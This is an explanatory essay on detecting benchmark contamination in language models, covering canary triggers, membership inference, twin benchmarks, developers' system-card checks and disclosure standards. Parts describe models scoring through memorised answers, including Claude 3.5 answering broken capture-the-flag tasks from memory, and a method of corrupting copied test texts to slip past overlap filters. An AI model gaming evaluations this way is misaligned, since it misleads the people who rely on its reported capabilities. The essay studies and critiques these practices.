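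This calculation is valid because the options were chosen at random, without reference to the model. A clean model may favour option A whenever it is unsure, but each trigger still has only a one-in-ten chance of matching. A single trigger is not enough, since with one trigger on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, two of five clean models matched by luck. With eight triggers, no clean model matched more than one, while all five models fine-tuned on the test matched at least seven.

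Unlike the order test and the watermark, this method needs only the model's answers, so it suits commercial models that reveal no probabilities. It is less proven for accidental leaks in pretraining, because the main experiments used models fine-tuned on the test set alone. One item in ten was fake, which is a large share for a real benchmark. Someone who inspects the file could also notice the repeated phrases and delete those items. Cheng, Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantee protects clean models from false accusations but does not ensure that the test catches contaminated ones.

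### Membership inference

Unlike either kind of mark, membership inference can in principle help with a benchmark that is already public, because training makes a model assign higher probability to the texts it learned from. The simplest version flags a test item if the model assigns it a probability above a cut-off.

A high probability for a benchmark item means little by itself, so researchers have tried comparing it with the probability a second model gives the same item, or with the probabilities the first model gives slightly altered copies. Another method looks only at the least probable tokens, on the theory that an unseen text will contain a few surprising words.

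*Do Membership Inference Attacks Work on Large Language Models?* (Duan, Suri and colleagues, 2024) tested five such methods on the Pythia models, whose training data is public. It measured success by AUC, the probability that a method gives a higher score to a random training text than to a random unseen one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method gives 1. On text from the whole training collection, the best result for the largest model (12 billion parameters) was 0.558. Only GitHub code gave results above 0.6.

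The paper gives two main reasons why these methods struggle to tell seen text from unseen text. The models saw most texts only about once among a huge number of others, which leaves little trace. Seen and unseen texts also overlap. On average, 32.5% of the 7-grams in unseen Wikipedia passages occurred somewhere in the training data. When a few words of a training text were changed, the methods often classified it as unseen, and did so more confidently than for texts that really were unseen. An outsider using them would therefore miss many of the rephrased copies that get past n-gram filters.

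Some earlier studies reported much better results, but they compared older training texts with unseen texts written later. A method can tell the two groups apart by topic or vocabulary. Braun cites work in which a classifier with no access to the model scored well on such comparisons.

Better membership inference methods help only somewhat. *Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes and Shumailov, 2025) tests one of the strongest known methods, which involves training many comparison models, on models of up to 1 billion parameters. The method beat guessing, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings. An outsider could not afford to train such comparison models for a leading commercial system.

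Braun argues that a negative result means little unless the tester reports a detection floor, the smallest number of copies of a test set that the method can reliably detect. He cites tests of seven methods on models that Oren and colleagues had deliberately contaminated. The AUCs ranged from 0.461 to 0.540 with one copy of a test set and from 0.488 to 0.519 with two, where 0.5 is chance level. Braun's own method, which examines a model's internal activations, also found no contamination in deliberately contaminated models. One result looked significant (p = 0.0075), but the p-value rose to 0.0745 once he allowed for the uncertainty in his correction.

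A leak can raise a score even when it is too small to detect. Single copies raised scores in Wei and colleagues' experiment, but the order test would probably have missed them, because it needed about four copies to detect a leak in a much smaller dataset.

### Twin benchmarks

An outsider can also look for inflated scores directly by writing a new test that closely resembles the old one, much as the 19-tray bakery problem resembles the original. In 2024, researchers wrote GSM1k, a set of 1,000 new problems resembling those in GSM8K. As Braun recounts, they matched the two tests on the share of people who solved each problem, the number of steps and the size of the answers. Some models scored up to 8 points lower on the new problems, while the leading models of the time showed little or no drop. Models that assigned higher probability to GSM8K's text tended to drop more.

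That correlation is evidence of memorisation, but the gap alone does not prove it. The new problems may be harder in some way that the matching missed, or a model may have adapted to GSM8K's style without memorising any of its problems. One partial check is to train a classifier to tell the two tests apart by their wording. If it succeeds, the tests differ in ways that might also affect the scores.

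The absence of a gap is just as ambiguous. An easier twin can hide the effect of a leak, as an easier clean subset can. What a model learns from the leaked items can also help it on the twin. For example, training Olmo 3 on half of MuSR helped it with the other half.

### Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic used several of these methods in its April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview. It searched its training data for one benchmark, CharXiv Reasoning, which asks about charts from scientific papers, and found most of the question-answer pairs. To estimate the effect on scores, it altered 100 items, for example by asking for the second-lowest line on a chart instead of the second-highest. Mythos Preview, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview and GPT-5.4 Pro all scored higher on the altered items. *Section 6*, a third-party summary of that part of the card, reports that Mythos Preview scored 83.2% on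 the original items and 85.1% on the altered ones.

Anthropic concludes that contamination probably contributed little to its CharXiv score. A large effect looks unlikely, but the variants may have been slightly easier, since all three models did better on them. If an uncontaminated model would have gained six points, Mythos Preview's gain of about two would suggest that contamination inflated its original score by about four. To rule this out, Anthropic would need results from a model known to be uncontaminated. With only 100 items, chance could also hide an effect of a few points.

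Anthropic checked models' answers on three versions of SWE-bench for signs of memorisation. A Claude-based auditor compared each answer with the gold patch and estimated the probability that the model had memorised it. Anthropic told the auditor to ignore similarities that any competent programmer would produce. A separate rule checked for copied comments. Anthropic then removed every problem on which any model's answer exceeded a threshold and recalculated the scores, repeating this across the full range of thresholds.

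Filtering at a threshold of 0.7 removed 8% to 15% of each benchmark and shrank Mythos Preview's lead over Claude Opus 4.6 by at most 3.5 points. The original leads were 13.1 points on SWE-bench Verified, 24.4 on Pro and 9.5 on Multilingual. Mythos Preview kept a substantial lead at every threshold, although the results became erratic once fewer than about 30 problems were left.

Publishing the whole range of thresholds spares readers from having to trust a single one, but they still have to trust the auditor. If a model remembers a repair and writes it in different words, the auditor may give it a low probability of memorisation, and the problem then stays in at almost every threshold. The analysis is also more about one model's lead over another than about the scores themselves. Anthropic says the pattern is consistent with Mythos Preview having memorised some of the harder problems. In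 one case, the model worked out and tested its own solution, then reproduced the exact helper functions of the gold patch.

OpenAI's audit gives another reason for caution about Mythos Preview's score of 93.9% on SWE-bench Verified. If about 82 of the 500 problems have serious faults, a model that solved all the others and none of these would score 83.6%, so Mythos Preview must have solved at least 51 of the faulty ones. It may have used each project's conventions to infer what the hidden tests required, or it may have memorised the original fixes. Its answers to those 82 problems would be the best place to look for memorisation.

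Anthropic ran Mythos Preview on BrowseComp, a test of web research, without search tools or extended reasoning. The model still answered 24.0% of the questions correctly, compared with 86.9% under normal conditions. Some of its long answers showed deduction, so Anthropic also counted only the short ones, of which 15.1% were correct. Anthropic considers this figure a better upper bound on memorisation. The bound is not strict, because a model may remember an answer only after reasoning towards it.

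Anthropic did not report a score for one benchmark, MMMU-Pro, which is based on university exams and textbooks. It had found many of the benchmark's images in its training data and had no way to estimate how much this inflated the score. Few of the questions were easy to alter without changing their difficulty, and those few were mostly about charts, so they would not represent the rest.

### Do private benchmarks last longer?

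If contamination were the main reason for rising scores, benchmarks with secret questions should stay difficult for longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, tested this on 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer reliably separate the best models. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in their scores:

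S = exp(−R²), where R = (first score − fifth score) / standard error of the difference.

The saturation score S is 1 when the gap is zero and 0.02 when the gap is twice the standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high saturation (S of 0.7 or more), and private benchmarks did not differ significantly from public ones. Akhtar and colleagues conclude that keeping a test private is not enough to prevent saturation.

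The comparison cannot support much more than that, because only four of the benchmarks were private. Even if all four had been unsaturated, the result would not have been clearly significant. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were saturated, so four chosen at random would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study therefore cannot rule out a large benefit from keeping benchmarks private.

The index also measures how close the top models' scores are, not how inflated they are. A leak that raised only one developer's score could widen the gaps between those scores and make the benchmark look less saturated. Test size affects the index by design, since a larger test has a smaller standard error. Age was one of the study's most consistent predictors of saturation. But the share of saturated benchmarks rose only from 42.9% among those up to two years old to 54.5% among those over five, and that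 trend was not significant by itself.

The result does show that benchmarks can saturate for reasons other than leaked questions. Models may have become better at the tasks, or developers may have trained them on similar problems. Either could be true even if the public benchmarks are also contaminated.

A test written after a model's training data ends gives clearer evidence. The 2026 USA Mathematical Olympiad took place in March, after the cut-off for Claude Mythos Preview, so leaked questions cannot explain the model's improvement over Claude Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview scored 97.6% on the six proof problems, and Opus 4.6 scored 42.3%. Two of the three judges were Anthropic models, but the third, Gemini 3.1 Pro, found no fault in 58 of the 60 solutions.

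## Why does a claim of novelty depend on the disclosed threshold?

An Olympiad problem written after a model's training data was collected cannot be in that data. For older material, a claim that the model did something new is only as strong as the search of its training data. The statement "This was not in the training data" is incomplete until the developer names the data searched, the matching rule, the match length and the flagging threshold.

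Suppose two developers, Alder and Birch, each test a model on 500 questions of 60 words, and both report "no contamination found". Alder searched all its training data, including the post-training data, and would have flagged any question that shared eight consecutive words with it. Birch searched only its pretraining data, and would have flagged a question if at least 80% of the question's 20-word sequences appeared there.

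| Possible leak | Could Alder have missed it? | Could Birch have missed it? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy in the pretraining data | No | No |
| Exact copy in the post-training data | No | Yes |
| Copy in the pretraining data with the 30th word changed | No | Yes |
| Paraphrase that shares no run of eight words | Yes | Yes |

A 60-word question contains 41 runs of 20 words. Changing the 30th word breaks 20 of them and leaves 51% intact, well below Birch's threshold. Birch's model could therefore have trained on all 500 questions and their answers, with small edits like this one, and "no contamination found" would still accurately describe the search. A reader who sees only those three words cannot tell whether the model trained on the questions.

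Developers make at least three kinds of novelty claim: that a model solved a problem it had not seen, that it wrote text it did not copy, and that it found something nobody had found before. Each claim needs different evidence.

### Solving an unseen problem

In 2023, OpenAI reported strong results for GPT-4 on problems from the contest site Codeforces and said it had found no contamination. Zhang and colleagues recount that an outside tester then found that GPT-4 solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 but none of the more recent ones. The sample was small and the newer problems may have been harder, but such a large drop is hard to explain without contamination.

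Broken tasks can also expose memorisation. Anthropic had announced rapid progress on capture-the-flag exercises, in which a model has to break into a computer system and retrieve a hidden string. Transluce, a research lab, found that Claude 3.5 gave correct answers to broken exercises. It could not have derived those answers from the exercises, so it must have remembered them. This test requires no threshold or access to the training data, but it cannot show whether the model had also memorised answers to the working exercises.

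Testing on problems newer than the training data avoids most of these difficulties, but only for a while. The 2026 Olympiad was new to Claude Mythos Preview, but Claude Opus 5 may have seen it in training, because Anthropic gives that model's knowledge cutoff as May 2026. A claim that problems are unseen therefore has to specify the model as well as the test.

Developers sometimes train on public test problems deliberately, and readers then need an accurate description of the training data more than a search for overlap. Anthropic first stated that Claude Opus 4.5 had trained only on the public training set of ARC-AGI-1, a benchmark of visual puzzles. In November 2025, it corrected this to say that the model had trained on a reshuffled mix of the public training and test sets. It also replaced its chart of public test scores with scores on a semi-private set it had not used in training. Readers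 of the original chart could have mistaken puzzles from the training data for unseen ones.

### Writing text that is not copied

Researchers measure the originality of a model's wording by n-gram novelty, the share of n-grams in its output that do not occur in the training data. The result depends heavily on n. If the training data consisted only of the 17-tray bakery problem and a model wrote the 19-tray version, only one word would differ, but 29% of the 5-grams, 67% of the 13-grams and all of the 15-grams would be novel.

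For this reason, Merrill, Elazar and Smith (2024) plot novelty across many values of n and compare it with the novelty of human writing in *Evaluating n-Gram Novelty of Language Models Using Rusty-DAWG*. They generated 500 texts of 1,000 tokens with Pythia-12B and searched the model's training set, the 334-billion-token Pile, for every n-gram in those texts. Their human baseline was Reddit posts and scientific papers written after the Pile's cutoff.

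| Length of n-gram (tokens) | Novel in the model's text | Novel in human text |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8% | 5% |
| 10 | 93% | 98% |
| 100 | 99% | 100% |

The model was slightly more original than people in short phrases but less original in sequences longer than four tokens. Many of the copied passages were software licences and standard code, including one 64-token sequence that occurs about 45,000 times in the Pile. Copying such common text is weak evidence of whether the model plagiarises distinctive text.

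The choice of baseline can reverse the conclusion. A quarter of the documents in the Pile's validation set, which should be separate from the training data, shared a run of 50 tokens with that data. With this set as the baseline, the model would have looked more original than human writers at every run length.

Lowering the sampling temperature to 0.5 cut the share of novel 10-grams from 93% to 71%, and larger models copied more. A claim that a model "writes original text" should therefore come with the sampling settings as well as the value of n.

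*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025), a tool from the Allen Institute for AI, applies the same idea to a single answer. It finds the longest runs of text in the answer that occur word for word in the model's 4.6 trillion training tokens. It keeps the runs made of the least common words, about 23 runs for an answer of typical length, and shows up to ten source documents for each. This takes about 4.5 seconds.

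In one example, a model wrote a Tolkien-style story, and the tool matched the phrase "I'm going on an adventure" to fan fiction about hobbits. In another, the model correctly solved a 2024 AIME problem, and the tool found one line of the model's calculation in the post-training data. That line calculates the number of ways to choose four things from ten (210) and could appear in any textbook, so the match does not show that the problem had leaked. Liu, Blanton and colleagues warn against treating a matching document as the cause of what the model wrote.

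The lack of a match is no more conclusive, and it is weak evidence that the content is new, especially for computer code. Renaming a variable leaves a program's behaviour unchanged but changes every run of text that contains the name. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on renamed code. The tool did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages longer than 15 tokens it scored 30 to 45 points lower than a rival method on a 100-point measure of how highly each tool ranks the true source.

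### Finding a result nobody had found

A mathematical result can be correct without being new. If a proof checker accepts a formal proof, and the formal statement expresses the intended problem, the theorem is true whatever the model trained on. Whether it is new depends on what other people have already proved, which only a literature search can address.

Skipping the second step led to a mistaken claim of novelty in October 2025. Kevin Weil, then an OpenAI vice president, announced that GPT-5 had solved 10 previously unsolved problems posed by Paul Erdős and made progress on 11 others. GPT-5 had found published papers that contained the solutions. Thomas Bloom, a mathematician who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, called the announcement "a dramatic misrepresentation". His site listed the problems as open only because he did not know of those papers.

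Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck, an OpenAI researcher who had also promoted the results, acknowledged that the model had found solutions in the literature. He argued that this was still valuable because such papers can be very hard to find. Bubeck's point and Bloom's are both fair, but only Bloom's bears on novelty. No overlap check could have supported the claim of novelty, because the problems had already been solved whether or not GPT-5 had trained on the papers.

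A literature search follows the same logic as an overlap check. "We found no earlier proof" means little unless readers know which databases, search terms and languages the search covered. An entry on a list of open problems shows only that the list's maintainer knows of no solution.

Unpublished work makes it harder to settle who discovered something first. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had spent 21 hours searching DNA databases and had found a new enzyme system. It resembles CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for gene editing. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, objected that the result was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude (CNN, 2026, *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*).

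Mestre did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it likelier that people had guided the search more than the announcement suggested. Anthropic had already said in September that Claude did not train on user transcripts and that its biologists could not read them, as The New York Times (2026) reported in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?*

If both accounts are accurate, two groups may have reached the same finding independently, and the remaining dispute is about credit. Anthropic's statement addresses the suspicion that the finding came from the team's conversations, but not how closely people guided the agents. Judging that would require the instructions the agents received.

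The statement also has to specify the model. Anthropic lists data from users who had opted in among the training sources for Claude Opus 4.5, but its descriptions of the training data for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5 do not mention user data. An overlap check could find sentences copied from the team's notes, but not the same idea in other words. Searching for the DNA sequence would not help, because it was already in the databases that the agents searched.

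### Completing a passage after its removal

A search can miss a copy, but a more basic problem is that a model can reproduce a passage even when the training data does not contain it under the chosen rule. Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* by retraining models from scratch.

They first trained models of up to 2.8 billion parameters on 33.6 billion tokens of educational web text. They then gave each model the first 25 tokens of every training document and checked whether it produced exactly the next 25. The 1.6-billion-parameter model did so for 151,598 passages. They slid a 50-token window over the training data and deleted every window that shared an n-gram with any of these passages. Finally, they trained a new model on the remaining data and repeated the test.

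With n set to 50, the filter deleted only exact copies, about 0.05% of the data, and the new models still completed up to 40% of the passages. When n was lowered to 5, the models still completed about 1%, and the filter deleted 31% of the data, more than most developers could give up.

The main explanation is near-copies. One genealogy site, for example, asks the same questions about the origin and crest of many different families. If the page for one surname is deleted, a model can still learn the template from the others. The researchers checked a few randomly chosen passages and found near-copies of every one. The passages that survived the strictest filter were mostly predictable patterns, such as counting in Roman numerals, and none seemed to require creativity.

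These results mean that a model's reciting a long passage does not prove that the exact passage was in its training data, although it is good evidence that something very similar was. And if a passage is absent under a 50-token rule, the model may still have learned it from a near-copy. Whether a passage counts as "in the training data" depends partly on the rule, since the same passage can be absent at n = 50 and present at n = 5 while the model's ability to complete it stays the same. A canary string is less affected by this problem, because a model cannot infer random digits from a template.

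Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues also showed that a developer could exploit the gap deliberately. They took recent texts of about 1,000 characters, including part of a news article, and made as many as 2,000 corrupted copies of each. One method replaced different tokens in each copy with random ones to break up the runs that an overlap check would match. Even a model with 0.5 billion parameters could reproduce a text exactly after fine-tuning on copies in which about half the tokens were random. Larger models generally did better.

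Another method randomly changed the case of letters, which changes the tokens but not the words. GPT-3's check would have caught that because it ignores case.

They argue that lowering n would not solve the problem, because the definition ignores how the developer made the data. Nobody could have produced the corrupted copies without the original text. That suggests a definition like Angulo and colleagues' privacy rule, which is even harder for an outsider to check than overlap. A strict n-gram rule is still useful for unmanipulated data, since it cut the completions from as many as 40% to about 1%. A developer who relies on such a rule should publish the value of n and add a measure that does not depend on exact wording.

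### What developers have disclosed

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues examined the flagship models of 30 developers that had published benchmark results. A model passed if its training data was public, or if its developer had published overlap figures for its benchmarks and clearly explained the method. The researchers did not assess how good the method was.

Nine models passed, four because their training data was public (Pythia, OLMo, RedPajama-INCITE and StarCoder 2) and five because their developers had published enough about their checks (OpenAI's GPT-4, Meta's Llama 3.1, Alibaba's Qwen2, Writer's Palmyra X and Apple's model). Alibaba, Writer and Apple supplied the necessary information only after the researchers contacted them. Gemini 1.5 Pro did not pass because Google had given too little detail about its method, and the researchers found no analysis for the other 20 models.

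Even for the models that passed, OpenAI covered only six of the eight public test sets on which it reported GPT-4's results, and Alibaba covered eight of 14. The rules also differed in ways that a summary would not show. Apple's filter ignored phrases that occurred 1,000 times or more, while GPT-3's filter ignored those in more than ten documents. If 500 pages quoted a test question, Apple's filter could remove them and GPT-3's would leave them in place.

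Disclosure since then has been uneven. Anthropic had published no contamination analysis for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but for Claude Opus 4.5 it gave its thresholds and described AIME material that its filters had missed. The training data descriptions in the cards for Claude Fable 5 (June 2026) and Claude Opus 5 (July 2026) mention deduplication and classification but give no thresholds. Unlike the Opus 4.5 card, neither card lists decontamination in its table of contents, although details could appear under individual benchmarks.

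*K2-Horizon*, published in November 2026, comes much closer to a report that readers can check. Its developers name the search tool and their changes to it, the match length, the score at which they remove a document, and the number of matches for each benchmark. They also say that the search will not find paraphrased or translated items. Most of the pretraining data is public, so readers can search it again with a different rule. The exceptions include about 1.9 trillion tokens of multilingual text, which the developers do not redistribute.

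The developers report 117,227 matches with MMLU in 66,296 documents, but not how many different MMLU questions those matches involve. The test has about 14,000 questions, so the matches could cover nearly all of them or a much smaller number that people quote often. The developers found no matches for GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA. This means that no document scored 0.85 or higher under their rule, but questions could still have leaked in documents that scored lower.

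### Reasons for withholding details

Developers often treat training data as confidential. Publishing it can also expose copyrighted, personal or toxic material, a risk that Liu, Blanton and colleagues acknowledge for OLMoTrace. Zhang and colleagues argue that a developer can report overlap without releasing any text. Under their protocol, outsiders publish the test questions and a script. The developer runs the script on its private data and returns an overlap score for each question, and the outsiders combine the scores and publish the totals. Almost all the developers Zhang and colleagues dealt with were willing to share such scores if they could leave out the question IDs and the matching text.

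Some legal worries remain, because a high overlap with a benchmark built from novels or news articles would suggest that the developer had collected those works. But this concern applies mainly to such benchmarks, and is no reason to withhold the match length and threshold for a maths test.

Another obstacle is the computation needed to search training sets, which can run to many terabytes. But the developer has to do the search only once. Anyone who has the score for each question can then try different flagging thresholds with almost no computation.

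Zhang and colleagues argue that overlap figures are worth publishing even though the methods miss paraphrases and confuse leaked questions with stock phrases. They compare the figures to confidence intervals, which statisticians publish because a result is hard to interpret without them. The comparison is generous because a confidence interval has a known error rate and most overlap checks do not, which is a reason to publish the error rate too.

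Incentives may be the largest obstacle to disclosure. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest in a standard protocol, but Zhang and colleagues could not get it widely adopted, which they blame on a lack of incentives for transparency. A developer that publishes an unflattering figure can look worse than a competitor that publishes nothing. Journals, leaderboard operators and customers could change that by refusing to accept an unexplained "no contamination found" as evidence.

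### The minimum a reader needs

To check a claim that test items were not in the training data, a reader needs at least the following:

- **Data:** the exact model, the training stages and datasets searched, and anything left out, including synthetic data
- **Benchmark:** the version used, and whether the search covered questions, answers, source passages or all of them
- **Matching rule:** whether it counts words, tokens or characters, how it treats capitals, punctuation and numbers, and whether it allows mismatches or ignores common phrases
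- **Match length:** the shortest shared run that counts
- **Flagging threshold:** the share that must match, and whether it is a share of the test item or of the training document
- **Result:** the number of different items flagged in each benchmark, what the developer did about them, and the scores on all items and on the clean subset
- **Errors:** how many known copies, paraphrases and translations the check caught, and how many unrelated texts it flagged

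All of this would fit on a page or two, and the developer could disclose it without releasing the training data. A file with the overlap score and the model's mark for each item would let readers apply their own thresholds and check whether Birch's "no contamination found" holds at a stricter one. They would still need Birch to search its post-training data.
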